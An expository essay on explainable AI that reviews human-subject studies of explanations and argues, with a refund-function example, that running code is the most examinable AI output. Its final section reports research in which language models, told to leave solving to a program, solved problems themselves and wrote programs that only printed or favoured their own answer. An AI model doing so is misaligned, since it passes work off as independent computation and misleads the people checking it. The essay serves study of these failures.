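Those participants had a lot of help. Experimenters led them through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and interpret them. The faults were also simple rules, so they could be explained briefly and accurately. Even so, some participants refused to believe explanations they had understood, because a human would never fail that way. Others saw elaborate tactics in an AI that was only attacking the nearest enemy.

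Sometimes there was nothing useful to explain. Druce and colleagues had earlier trained an agent that appeared to dodge enemies skilfully in the Atari game Amidar. They wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", but couldn't get sensible ones. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, so an explanation that said it was avoiding enemies would have been false, even if users liked it.

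### The apartment experiments

Rudin proposed using a model that people can follow instead of explaining a black box. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a model helps the people who use it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants on Mechanical Turk and pre-registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

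Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw a "clear" model, which showed the formula and its numbers, and others saw a "black box" that showed only the prediction. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

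In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For each of the twelve test apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The experiment therefore measured how well participants could predict the model's output separately from how well they estimated prices.

The clear model with two features was the easiest to predict. But on ordinary apartments, people followed it no more closely than they followed the black box with eight features. They would have done better to follow either model, because the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions. Participants reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the clear two-feature model on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

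The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who could see the formula made less accurate estimates than those with a black box, and participants with no model did best.

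The other three experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Correction of the model's large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse with a clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Worse with a clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with a clear model, but no significant difference after a warning |

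Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two causes. One is information overload, in which the numbers in the formula take up people's attention and they fail to notice that the apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure already seen. In the first two experiments, each participant's guess at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who knew the formula guessed accurately, so the figure in front of them was too high. People with a black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower.

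The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and without a warning the clear model still made people worse at correcting the mistake. Anchoring on a written guess therefore can't be the whole cause. When a warning in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and told them to take it into account, people did equally well with either model, as they should if the problem was that they had not noticed the layout. The overload account also fits a later analysis of the first two experiments, in which people using the clear model with eight features did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices.

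Nobody measured overload directly, though, and the word seems strong for the fourth experiment, where the formula had only two features. Still, distraction is a better explanation than people trusting the formula more because they understood it. A warning would help in either case, but greater trust should also have made people follow the clear model more closely on ordinary apartments, and they did not.

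This result suggests that visible workings are not enough to protect people from a system's mistakes. The fault was on the screen, where the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used that number to design their unusual apartments, and they remark that a black box's weakness would have been harder to find. Seeing the formula helped people who were looking for faults in the model, but it slightly hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. A clerk with the thirty-day rule on the screen could likewise be so busy counting days that they miss a recorded delivery date that is earlier than the order.

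The result also seems to conflict with Turek's lesson that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. One likely reason is that the StarCraft participants learned about the AI's failures directly, while the apartment participants had to infer a failure from a formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimates first, and perhaps hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. They caution that they tested one kind of model, in one domain, on non-experts.

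### Wrong labels and game agents

Saliency maps did no better in a test of whether people could predict an image classifier's mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers a picture and its correct label, told them that a classifier had mislabeled the picture, and asked which of five other labels it had chosen. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, made by three methods.

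Workers chose correctly 81% of the time without maps and 73% of the time with them. Because the two groups saw different pictures and most workers were in both groups, Shen and Huang ran a stricter experiment with the same pictures and separate groups. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them. From both experiments, which collected 3,800 answers from 150 workers, they estimated that the maps reduced accuracy by roughly 10%.

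The maps lowered accuracy most when the classifier had confused similar-looking objects or relied on the surroundings, as when it labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. In the stricter experiment, accuracy on similar-looking objects was 84% without maps and 66% with them. Workers without maps could presumably choose the label that best fit the object's appearance, and the maps may have led workers away from a good guess. When the classifier had used only part of an object or identified a different one, workers with maps did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

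One of the three methods was GradCAM, which had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. A map can therefore depend on what the network has learned and still not help people predict its mistakes. But Shen and Huang showed all the maps together, so one good map on its own might have done better.

Researchers at Oregon State University compared different forms of explanation for a game-playing agent. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, reviews this work, starting with Anderson and colleagues' study of the agent that overestimated damage to friendly forces. The agent controlled a tank and chose which of four quadrants to attack. One group of participants saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, and a fourth saw both maps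 and bars. Participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and then described in writing how it worked.

No form of explanation was clearly best. Only people who saw both maps and bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw no explanations. The bars helped more than the maps in predicting the next move, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and people showed no sign of improving with practice.

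The team then built an agent that planned by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves, and showed people the tree. In a study of 22 students, those who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those who saw explanations of an agent that did not look ahead. This suggests that the students who saw the tree engaged more, but not necessarily that they were more accurate.

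The bigger success came from a review procedure based on one the US Army had used since the 1970s. Participants said what they expected the agent to do, watched what it did, and then wrote down what had happened and why. People who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems each, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but didn't follow it. They also found more of the agent's ten known faults, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The improvement therefore came from how people used the explanations. The third apartment experiment suggests the same, since people there also committed to an answer before seeing the model's.

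### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have not overturned this picture, but they show more clearly how much explanations add to decisions and when. Earlier successes were often hard to interpret because, as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out, most came from settings where the AI was much more accurate than people. There, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

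Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles and separated the effect of explanations from the effect of having an AI. People with an AI and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, which puts the average participant ahead of about 70% of the unaided group. Their advantage over people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation was only 0.09 standard deviations, which puts the average participant ahead of about 54% of that group. Without the studies at high risk of bias, this advantage was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Explanations based on features, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly in their effect. These figures cover only decisions with two possible answers, and Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's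 output.

Language models have made explanations more fluent, which can make the problem worse. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and most also saw its explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't make them significantly more accurate.

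Explanations from a language model worked much better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw these explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answers and 60% for the model alone. When the model was wrong, people who saw the explanations still answered correctly 47.5% of the time, more than any other group.

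The difference may be that people can check an LSAT answer. The question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and find the bad step, whereas even a careful reader can't tell from a table whether a student passed. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argued that people and an AI together outperform either alone only when the explanation helps people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the AI reached it. The two experiments from 2026 fit this idea, although they differ in too many ways to be a direct test of it.

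To benefit from explanations, people may also need to find out afterwards whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none of them varied it experimentally. Feedback is not enough by itself, since Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was correct, and their explanations still did not help.

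Explanations can also help people decide when to leave a task to the AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) let domain experts delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Experts who first received explanations of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on an AI more when its explanations gave a range of values that would change the outcome, though greater reliance is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case.

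In the largest recent analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI, including language models. They found that AI improved people's performance more in studies where it gave an explanation. This comparison was exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as how good the AI was. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

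## Why running code can be examined more closely than other outputs

The explanations that helped people most were ones they could check for themselves, as with the LSAT questions. A program gives people more to check than an explanation does, because the program itself makes the decision. The argument that running code is the most examinable thing an AI system can produce has four premises:

1. The programming language, not the author, fixes what the program means.
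2. The text that people read is the thing that runs, so the account and the behaviour cannot drift apart.
3. People can keep the program and rerun it without the model that wrote it.
4. An examiner can run the program on inputs of their own choosing, alter one line and run it again.

All four need qualifying, but a small example shows why they are attractive.

### One refund rule in four forms

The shop now refunds the full price of an item returned within 30 days of delivery, half the price up to day 60, and nothing after that. The owner intends "within 30 days" to include day 30. A customer who returns an £80 kettle on day 30 should get £80, but the AI system treats day 30 as too late for a full refund, and the customer gets £40. How easily the owner can discover the mistake depends on what the system produces.

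If the system produces only an answer, the owner sees "£40". Half price is an ordinary refund, so nothing looks wrong unless the owner checks the dates and works out the amount. Even then, the owner can't tell whether the system treats every return on day 30 this way or miscounted the days for this kettle. Asking about other returns would help, but a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

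If the AI system produces prose, the owner might read, "Customers get the full price within 30 days, half up to 60 days and nothing after that." This matches the policy, so the owner approves it. The mistake arises only when a model or a clerk applies the sentence, because "within 30 days" can be read to include or exclude day 30. The more exact wording "fewer than 30 days" would reveal the mistake to a careful reader, but it wouldn't show whether the shop's refunds follow it.

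A network trained on past refunds might take the number of days and return the share of the price to refund. On day 30 it returns 0.5. The owner can find the fault by running the network for every day from 0 to 90 and seeing that the score drops a day early. But nothing in the weights shows that day 30 is worth testing, and if the network had thirty inputs instead of one, the owner could not try every combination. The owner also could not fix the fault by correcting a single number. Someone would have to retrain the network on better examples and then test all of it again, because training can shift other scores too.

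The system could also produce this function, a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns a result:

```python
def refund(price, days):
    if days < 30:
        return price
    if days <= 60:
        return price / 2
    return 0
```

The symbol `<` means "less than", and `<=` means "less than or equal to". Anyone who compares the second line with the policy can see that day 30 misses the full refund, and running `refund(80, 30)` confirms it by returning 40. If the owner changes `<` to `<=` in that line and runs the function again, it returns 80. The function also shows where to test, because the share of the price can change only around days 30 and 60:

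| Day of return | Policy | Function as written | Function after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | £80 | £80 | £80 |
| 30 | £80 | £40 | £80 |
| 31 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| 60 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| 61 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

An owner who can't read Python could still find the fault by running the function with these numbers of days, and one who can read it might overlook a missing equals sign, so it helps to be able to both read the code and run it. The function also gives an answer in cases that nobody considered. If a wrong delivery date makes the number of days −3, the shop pays the full price, because −3 is less than 30. The function doesn't show whether day 30 should count, since the same six lines would be correct if the owner had meant "fewer than 30 days".

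Reading a program's code can reveal a fault that can't be seen from its correct answer. *Why Synthesis Coding Still Writes Code in the Age of LLMs*, a programmer's blog post, describes a puzzle in which the player must combine 6, 8, 6, 4 and 5, in that order, to make 37. A language model wrote a program to search for a solution and reported 6 × 8 ÷ 6 × 4 + 5, which is correct. But the program never tried parentheses, which the rules allowed, so it could miss solutions to other puzzles of the same kind.

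### What the language fixes

The meaning of "within 30 days" depends partly on what the writer intended and how the reader takes it, whereas the rules of Python fully determine the meaning of `days < 30`. The expression is false on day 30, even if the request to the model plainly included that day. Two people who disagree about a refund can therefore establish what the function does and limit their argument to what it should do.

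This holds for odd inputs as well. If a web form supplies the price as text instead of a number, the function returns the text "80" on day 10 and stops with an error on day 45, because Python can't divide text by two. A reader who knows the rules of the language can predict this unplanned behaviour, or run the function to see it.

However, Python doesn't determine what `days` stands for. The value could be the number of days since the order or since the delivery, and Python would treat both the same way. To find out, the owner has to look at the part of the program that supplies the number, and perhaps at how the warehouse records deliveries.

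The six lines also depend on things outside them. The same line that halves £81 gives £40.50 in Python 3 but £40 in Python 2, an older version of the language that discarded the fraction when dividing one whole number by another. The code that counts the days probably relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code) and on the computer's settings. At half past midnight in London in July, it is still the previous day on a server set to Universal Time, so a customer who returns a kettle then, on day 31, could get the refund for day 30.

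Some programming languages deliberately leave the meaning of source code undefined for certain inputs. The C standard, for example, does not define the result of an addition that exceeds the largest value a signed integer can hold. Programmers call this undefined behaviour. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, may then do anything, including leaving out a safety check that the programmer wrote.

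The source code therefore fixes the meaning only together with a particular version of the language, its libraries and its settings. The owner sees only part of this in the six lines, but an examiner can record all of it and can choose a language with few gaps. There is no similar way to fix the meaning of the sentence about 30 and 60 days.

### Whether the text is what runs

A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe a model because it is separate from the model. When the owner reads the refund function, however, they are reading the code that makes the decision.

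Writing an explanation as code doesn't give it this advantage. Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, proposed short programs as explanations of opaque models. Their method resembles LIME, but it looks for a very short program instead of a linear model. In an example using hospital readmission data, the program described a decision tree almost correctly but assumed the patient was alive. Singh and colleagues note that a longer program can be more accurate. But a program of any length only describes the model and doesn't produce its outputs, so the description can be wrong.

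Source code can also contain comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to judge code that AI models had written. One task was to find the most frequent pair of letters in a string and to break ties alphabetically. None of the five suggested programs was correct. One of them didn't break ties alphabetically, although its opening comment described it as doing so. A participant accepted this program and named the comments as a key reason.

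Many people will also ask the model what its program does. *Between the Commits* (2026) studied a codebase written entirely by AI and checked what the AI systems said about it during development. It found errors in about 10% of their explanations of how something in the code worked. Anyone who reads such an explanation instead of the program is again relying on an account that can differ from the program's behaviour.

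Even the lines that do run must first be translated, and Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used this step to hide a change from anyone reading the source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how he altered a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this alteration. But the compiler was itself written in C, so Thompson added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the compiled version.

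Thompson needed to compile this version only once. He could then remove both alterations from the source code, because the altered compiler put them back whenever it compiled its own clean source. The login program still accepted the secret password, though neither its source code nor the compiler's contained any trace of the password. Thompson concluded that no amount of examining source code protects people who use untrusted code.

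The programmer Russ Cox later asked Thompson for the original code and ran it. According to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023), it has only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. In the 1970s, another Unix group had received a copy of the altered compiler without knowing what it was. They became suspicious because they saw it grow each time it compiled itself, which they could not have learned from its source code.

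*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a systematic defence against subverted compilers, which checks whether a compiler matches its source code. In the simplest case, an examiner compiles the source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final output is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, the source code accurately represents that compiler. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers. Wheeler points out that a compiler can pass and still be malicious, but people can then find the malicious code by reading the source.

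A compiler can therefore make a program behave differently from its source code. But one compiler serves many programs, so checking it once benefits everyone who reads the source of any of them, whereas a post-hoc explanation can be wrong in a different way for every model and every case. The benefit depends on people carrying out the check, and research!rsc remarks that hardly anyone confirms that the software they download matches its published source code.

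### Keeping the program without the model

A shop that relies on the model's answers alone needs the model for every return, and the supplier may change or withdraw that model. The function needs only Python, so if a customer complains a year later, the owner can run the version the shop was using at the time.

However, generated programs don't always run on another computer. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave three coding agents the same 100 tasks and asked for everything needed to reproduce the result. When they tried the 300 projects on a clean machine, only 68.3% ran without changes, including 89.2% of the Python projects but 44.0% of the Java projects. Most failures came from mistakes in the code, such as wrong file paths, rather than from missing libraries.

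Vangala and colleagues also found that projects typically declared 3 packages of outside code but used 37 on average when they ran, because packages depend on other packages. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes than these did, but better models won't necessarily reduce the number of undeclared packages, which results from how people build software. An owner who wants to rerun a program in five years should keep copies of the packages too.

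The program's inputs may also change. *Why Synthesis Coding Still Writes Code in the Age of LLMs* mentions that programs that read live data, the current configuration or a random number can behave differently even if nobody has edited them. Keeping the source code does not preserve the data a program used in an earlier run.

The third premise fails outright for programs that call a model while they run. The shop might want to refund broken goods in full, whatever the date, and add two lines at the start of the function:

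```python
    if ask_model("Did it arrive broken? " + message) == "yes":
        return price
```

These lines are easy to read, but they show very little about which messages lead to a full refund. That depends on the weights of the model that `ask_model` calls. The model's answers may vary from one run to the next, and if the supplier replaces the model, the shop's refunds will change even though the source code stays the same.

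*Tracing “Toxicity” Through Code* (2023), a humanities essay that treats reading source code as a form of explanation, examines a real program with this structure. The program, from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, compares two models that classify online comments as toxic or not. The essay follows the word "toxicity" through the layers of the software, which in its words "obscure even as they reveal". This leads to a collection of more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments and the questions that paid workers answered about them. It shows readers where the program's definition of toxicity came from, but not how either model will classify a new comment.

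Code around a model is still useful. In the refund function, the owner can see which question goes to the model and what can happen as a result. A "yes" leads to a full refund, and any other answer leads to the ordinary rule, so even a wrong answer cannot make the shop pay more than the price of the item. If the program also records each message and answer, the owner can later see which refunds depended on the model.

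### Choosing inputs and changing a line

A customer who asks "Why not the full price?" can get an exact answer from the function. Running it for day 29 with everything else the same gives a refund of £80, which SHAP's averages couldn't show. An examiner can also change one line, keep the inputs the same, and attribute any difference in the result to that line, if the program doesn't involve chance or outside data.

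Changing a line of code can also show whether a set of tests catches mistakes. *Why Synthesis Coding Still Writes Code in the Age of LLMs* describes a program that calculates medians. For the values 2 and 10, it should return their average, 6. The blogger made a copy that returned the lower value, 2, and ran the original tests on it. The copy failed, so the tests would have caught that mistake if the model had made it.

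People have to use these opportunities, though. In the study by Ferdowsi and colleagues, three participants accepted programs that handled ties wrongly. One never ran the code. The other two ran it only on the example they had received and didn't notice that the example contained a tie.

Those three used an ordinary editor. Other participants used one that continuously displayed the values the program computed at each line, and none of them misjudged the code or ran out of time before finishing their checks. With so few participants, the difference could be chance. But it fits a complaint from Observable, a software company with an interest in the matter, that a system can behave like a black box even when its code is fully visible, because its intermediate values stay hidden.

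Running the code is already the most common check among scientists who program. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a task for which they had used AI. Running the code came up in 52.8% of them, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. Each researcher described only one task and may have left out some checks. Running a program once and getting a plausible result is a much weaker check than deliberately trying day 30. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was also not reliably related to the methods they reported.

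An author can also make a program hard to examine deliberately. For whole numbers of days, this line does exactly what the six-line function does, including the mistake on day 30:

```python
f=lambda p,d:p*(2-(d>29)-(d>60))/2
```

An examiner can still test a refund program that is hard to read, for example by running it for day 30 and getting £40. But testing covers only the cases that someone tries. A program could follow the policy until 1 January and then stop paying refunds. A test in December would not reveal this unless the examiner changed the computer's date, though the date would be easy to spot if the code were readable. If someone has deliberately scrambled a long program, the examiner can run all of it and still understand very little, much as with a neural network.

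### A neural network is also a program

The four premises about code also hold for a network whose weights are public. Arithmetic determines what the weights do, and the weights in the file are the ones that produce the answers. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the network without the people or the algorithm that trained it, choose the inputs, change a weight and run it again. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) describes a network's weights as a compiled program for an unusual kind of machine. So if the four premises were enough to make something legible, such networks would be legible too.

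Microgpt, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, makes the problem easy to see. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes it as a single Python file that trains a small language model and generates text with it, without outside libraries. In a note at the top of the file, Karpathy calls it "the complete algorithm". One version, available on a university course page, *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), has 4,192 weights and was trained on 32,033 first names to produce new ones.

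A programmer can read the file and learn how the model turns one letter into probabilities for the next. The file doesn't show why the model gives one letter a higher probability than another after "k", because that depends on the model's 4,192 weights. Someone could write those weights out as Python too, in lines such as `h3 = 0.41*x1 - 1.08*x2`. A network with a million weights would need about a million multiplications. Each would be as exact as `days < 30`, but reading them wouldn't help anyone work out what the network does with a late return.

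In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that training goes directly from an objective to a set of weights, with "never anything like source code in the middle". Writing the weights out in Python does not supply the missing source code, just as spelling out a program's machine instructions in English would not.

The main difference between the refund function and the million lines is that the function's parts have meanings of their own. `days` stands for one thing throughout, so a reader who knows what it means can understand each line that uses it. Olah considers this more important than modularity, the division of a program into pieces that people can examine separately. A program written as one enormous function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be much harder. The number of possible inputs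 grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, so nobody can understand a large system by going through its inputs. People have to understand it piece by piece, which they can do only if the pieces have meanings.

Names make these meanings easier to find. The variables in the one-line version of the refund rule have meanings too, but the names `p` and `d` don't make them clear. *What Is Code?* (2026) argues that code is a model of its subject as well as a set of instructions, and that its names express much of that model. But a wrong name can mislead people just as a wrong comment can, since Python would run the function the same way if `days` counted weeks.

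Modularity limits how much a person has to read and how far a change can spread. The owner can examine the refund function without reading the code that sends emails or counts stock. Changing `<` to `<=` in that function affects only returns on day 30. In a typical neural network, changing one weight can slightly alter the answers to many inputs.

Brevity helps because a reader can keep the whole rule in mind, but the one-line version is harder to read than the six-line one. *What Is Code?* describes a case where an intermediate length worked best for explaining how a database keeps simultaneous transactions apart. Plain English was too vague and Java too verbose, but a single page of semi-formal notation made the design clear. No computer could run that page as it stood, so its clarity did not come from being executable.

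Researchers can also make parts of a neural network legible. In an image network, Olah and colleagues found units that respond to cars, and could see from the weights that these units detect windows above wheels. They treat "car detector" as a variable name that people add afterwards. They understood the weights of curve-detecting units well enough to rewrite that part of the network by hand. But Olah also describes many units that respond to several unrelated things, which makes their weights much harder to interpret. The refund function already comes with names and separate parts, so the reader only has to check that they are accurate.

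### Proofs, and the sense in which the claim holds

People may be able to examine a machine-checked proof more closely than a program. The proof is a chain of logical steps in a formal language, and a checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The owner could ask for a proof that the refund function pays the full price for every whole number of days from 0 to 30. No such proof exists for the function as written, and any attempt to construct one will fail at day 30. Once the function is corrected, there is a proof, and the owner doesn't have to follow its steps. The owner only needs to read the statement at the top and trust the checker, which can be much smaller than the programs it helps to check.

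Such a proof has the advantages that code has under the four premises. A formal language fixes its meaning, anyone can recheck it without the model that wrote it, and an examiner can change a line and see whether the checker still accepts the proof. It also covers every case in its statement, while running the function on chosen days usually covers only some of them.

But a proof establishes only its statement. If the owner writes "fewer than 30 days" in the statement by mistake, the checker will accept a proof that the faulty function satisfies it, and if the statement stops at day 30, the proof doesn't cover day 45. A proof also depends on its assumptions. Wheeler proved that the double-compiling test works, but notes that an attacker can still defeat it by making one of the proof's assumptions false. Even with a proof, the shop still needs the function to pay refunds, and anyone who wants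 to know what the function does on day 45 can run it.

Running code is therefore the most examinable output only in a limited sense. Among outputs that can do the job themselves, a short program with meaningful names and separate parts lets someone who knows the language learn more about what will happen, and in which cases, than a bare answer, a prose rule or a network does. A program with a proof is better than a program alone for establishing something about every case. A customer who can't read Python will learn more from the sentence about 30 and 60 days, provided somebody else has checked that the shop's refunds follow it.

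## Programs produced in place of bare answers and opaque decision rules

A shop can ask for a refund program instead of a series of verdicts, and similar choices come up elsewhere. A language model can answer an arithmetic question directly or write a program that calculates the answer. A system searching for a mathematical object can output a long list of numbers or a few lines of code that generate the list. An agent that plays a game or schedules jobs can follow a network's weights or a readable rule. Researchers have tried programs in all these settings, and what people could learn from them varied widely.

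### Word problems and logic puzzles

A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows a language model's attempt to work this out in prose. The model correctly added the sales to get 132, but then subtracted the returned loaves too and arrived at 62. The correct answer is 74, because the returned loaves add to the stock.

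In PAL, short for "program-aided language models", the model writes Python and the Python interpreter calculates the answer. The prompt contains a few worked examples in which lines of code carry out the reasoning. It leaves out their final answers, since the interpreter will supply those. For the bakery, a program in this style would be:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold = 93 + 39
loaves_returned = 6
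answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold + loaves_returned
```

Running it gives 74. Anyone who wonders what would happen if the store returned ten loaves can change the 6 and get 78.

But the interpreter would not have prevented the mistake in the prose answer, because the arithmetic there (200 − 132 − 6 = 62) was right. If the model had put a minus sign before `loaves_returned`, Python would also have calculated 62. The guarantee of faithfulness therefore covers only the step from the program to the answer. The four lines might not match the question, and they don't show how the model got from the question to the code. A reader could at least see the wrong sign and correct it.

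Sometimes translating the question into code is nearly the whole task. One of Gao and colleagues' examples lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, three fridges and several other things, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program lists the vegetables with their quantities, and Python adds them up. Whoever writes the program has to decide which items are vegetables, and the code records only the result of that decision.

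Gao and colleagues built PAL mainly to get more accurate answers. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, PAL solved 72.0% of the problems in a standard set of school word problems, compared with 65.6% when the same model reasoned in prose. When they replaced a number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, PAL still solved 61.2%, but prose reasoning solved only 23.1%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the prose was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, which suggests the model's errors were mostly in arithmetic. Current models calculate far better than Codex did, so PAL's advantage in accuracy has probably shrunk, but its programs are still more legible than prose because a reader can rerun them with other numbers.

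In DARPA's terms, a program that a network writes to answer a question is an interpretable model, although it covers only that question. It replaces a calculation the network would otherwise do internally, whereas model induction would approximate that calculation.

Some puzzles are awkward to write as a sequence of calculations, because solving them means trying possibilities and ruling them out. For these, *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) has the model describe the problem in a formal language and leave the rest to a solver. In one type of puzzle, the solver searches for values that meet every stated condition. If there are five books on a shelf and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one, the model writes that each book has a position from 1 to 5 and that `blue_book > yellow_book`. On five sets of logic problems, this improved performance by 18.4% on average over reasoning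 in prose. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought* (Lyu and colleagues, 2023) also has the model write formal steps for an interpreter to execute.

Pan and colleagues describe the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The solver's answer follows from the formulas even if they misstate the puzzle, but it is then the answer to a different puzzle. When the solver reports an error, Logic-LM passes the message to the model, which revises the formulas. This can repair a formula that the solver can't process, but it doesn't help if the model wrote a valid formula that misstates the puzzle, such as `blue_book < yellow_book`.

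*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this brittleness among the basic weaknesses of such methods, since a small mistranslation can badly distort the result. The LINC system translates each problem several times and takes the most common answer, which removes occasional slips but not a misreading that the model makes most of the time. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) starts from an idealised case with no errors or ambiguity in the translation. For a yes-or-no question, the solver checks separately whether the facts are consistent with "yes" and with "no". If only one is possible, that is the answer. Because the solver is exact, the only uncertainty is in the translation.

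### What happens before the program

Recent models write a long text before the program, which gives researchers some view of how they translate the problem into code. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 such texts and the programs that followed. They told three models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic grids and a block-stacking task, and to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the texts, the model tried out or ruled out possible answers anyway.

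Most programs then searched for the answer again from scratch. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 reused some part of the answer from the text, and 47 of these only printed an answer that the model had already worked out. A program that only prints "Monday, 10:00" is easy to read, and its code shows exactly what it will print, but it is no better than a bare answer because it would print the same thing for any other set of diaries.

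The difference matters when the model has made a mistake. If the answer in the text was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, whereas 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were. If the answer in the text was right, both types of program usually passed, so someone who checks only the output can't tell them apart. Someone reading the code can easily spot a printed answer. It would be harder to notice that a program searches in an order the model chose to put its own answer first, as 28 programs did in some form.

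Warning the models not to solve the problem in the text reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the names and times with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This cut the amount of text devoted to solving by 97% without reducing accuracy. They tested the method on only two models and two scheduling tasks, and it works only if the values can be separated from the rest of the problem. It also makes the program more useful to a reader, because a program written without the values has to handle other values too.

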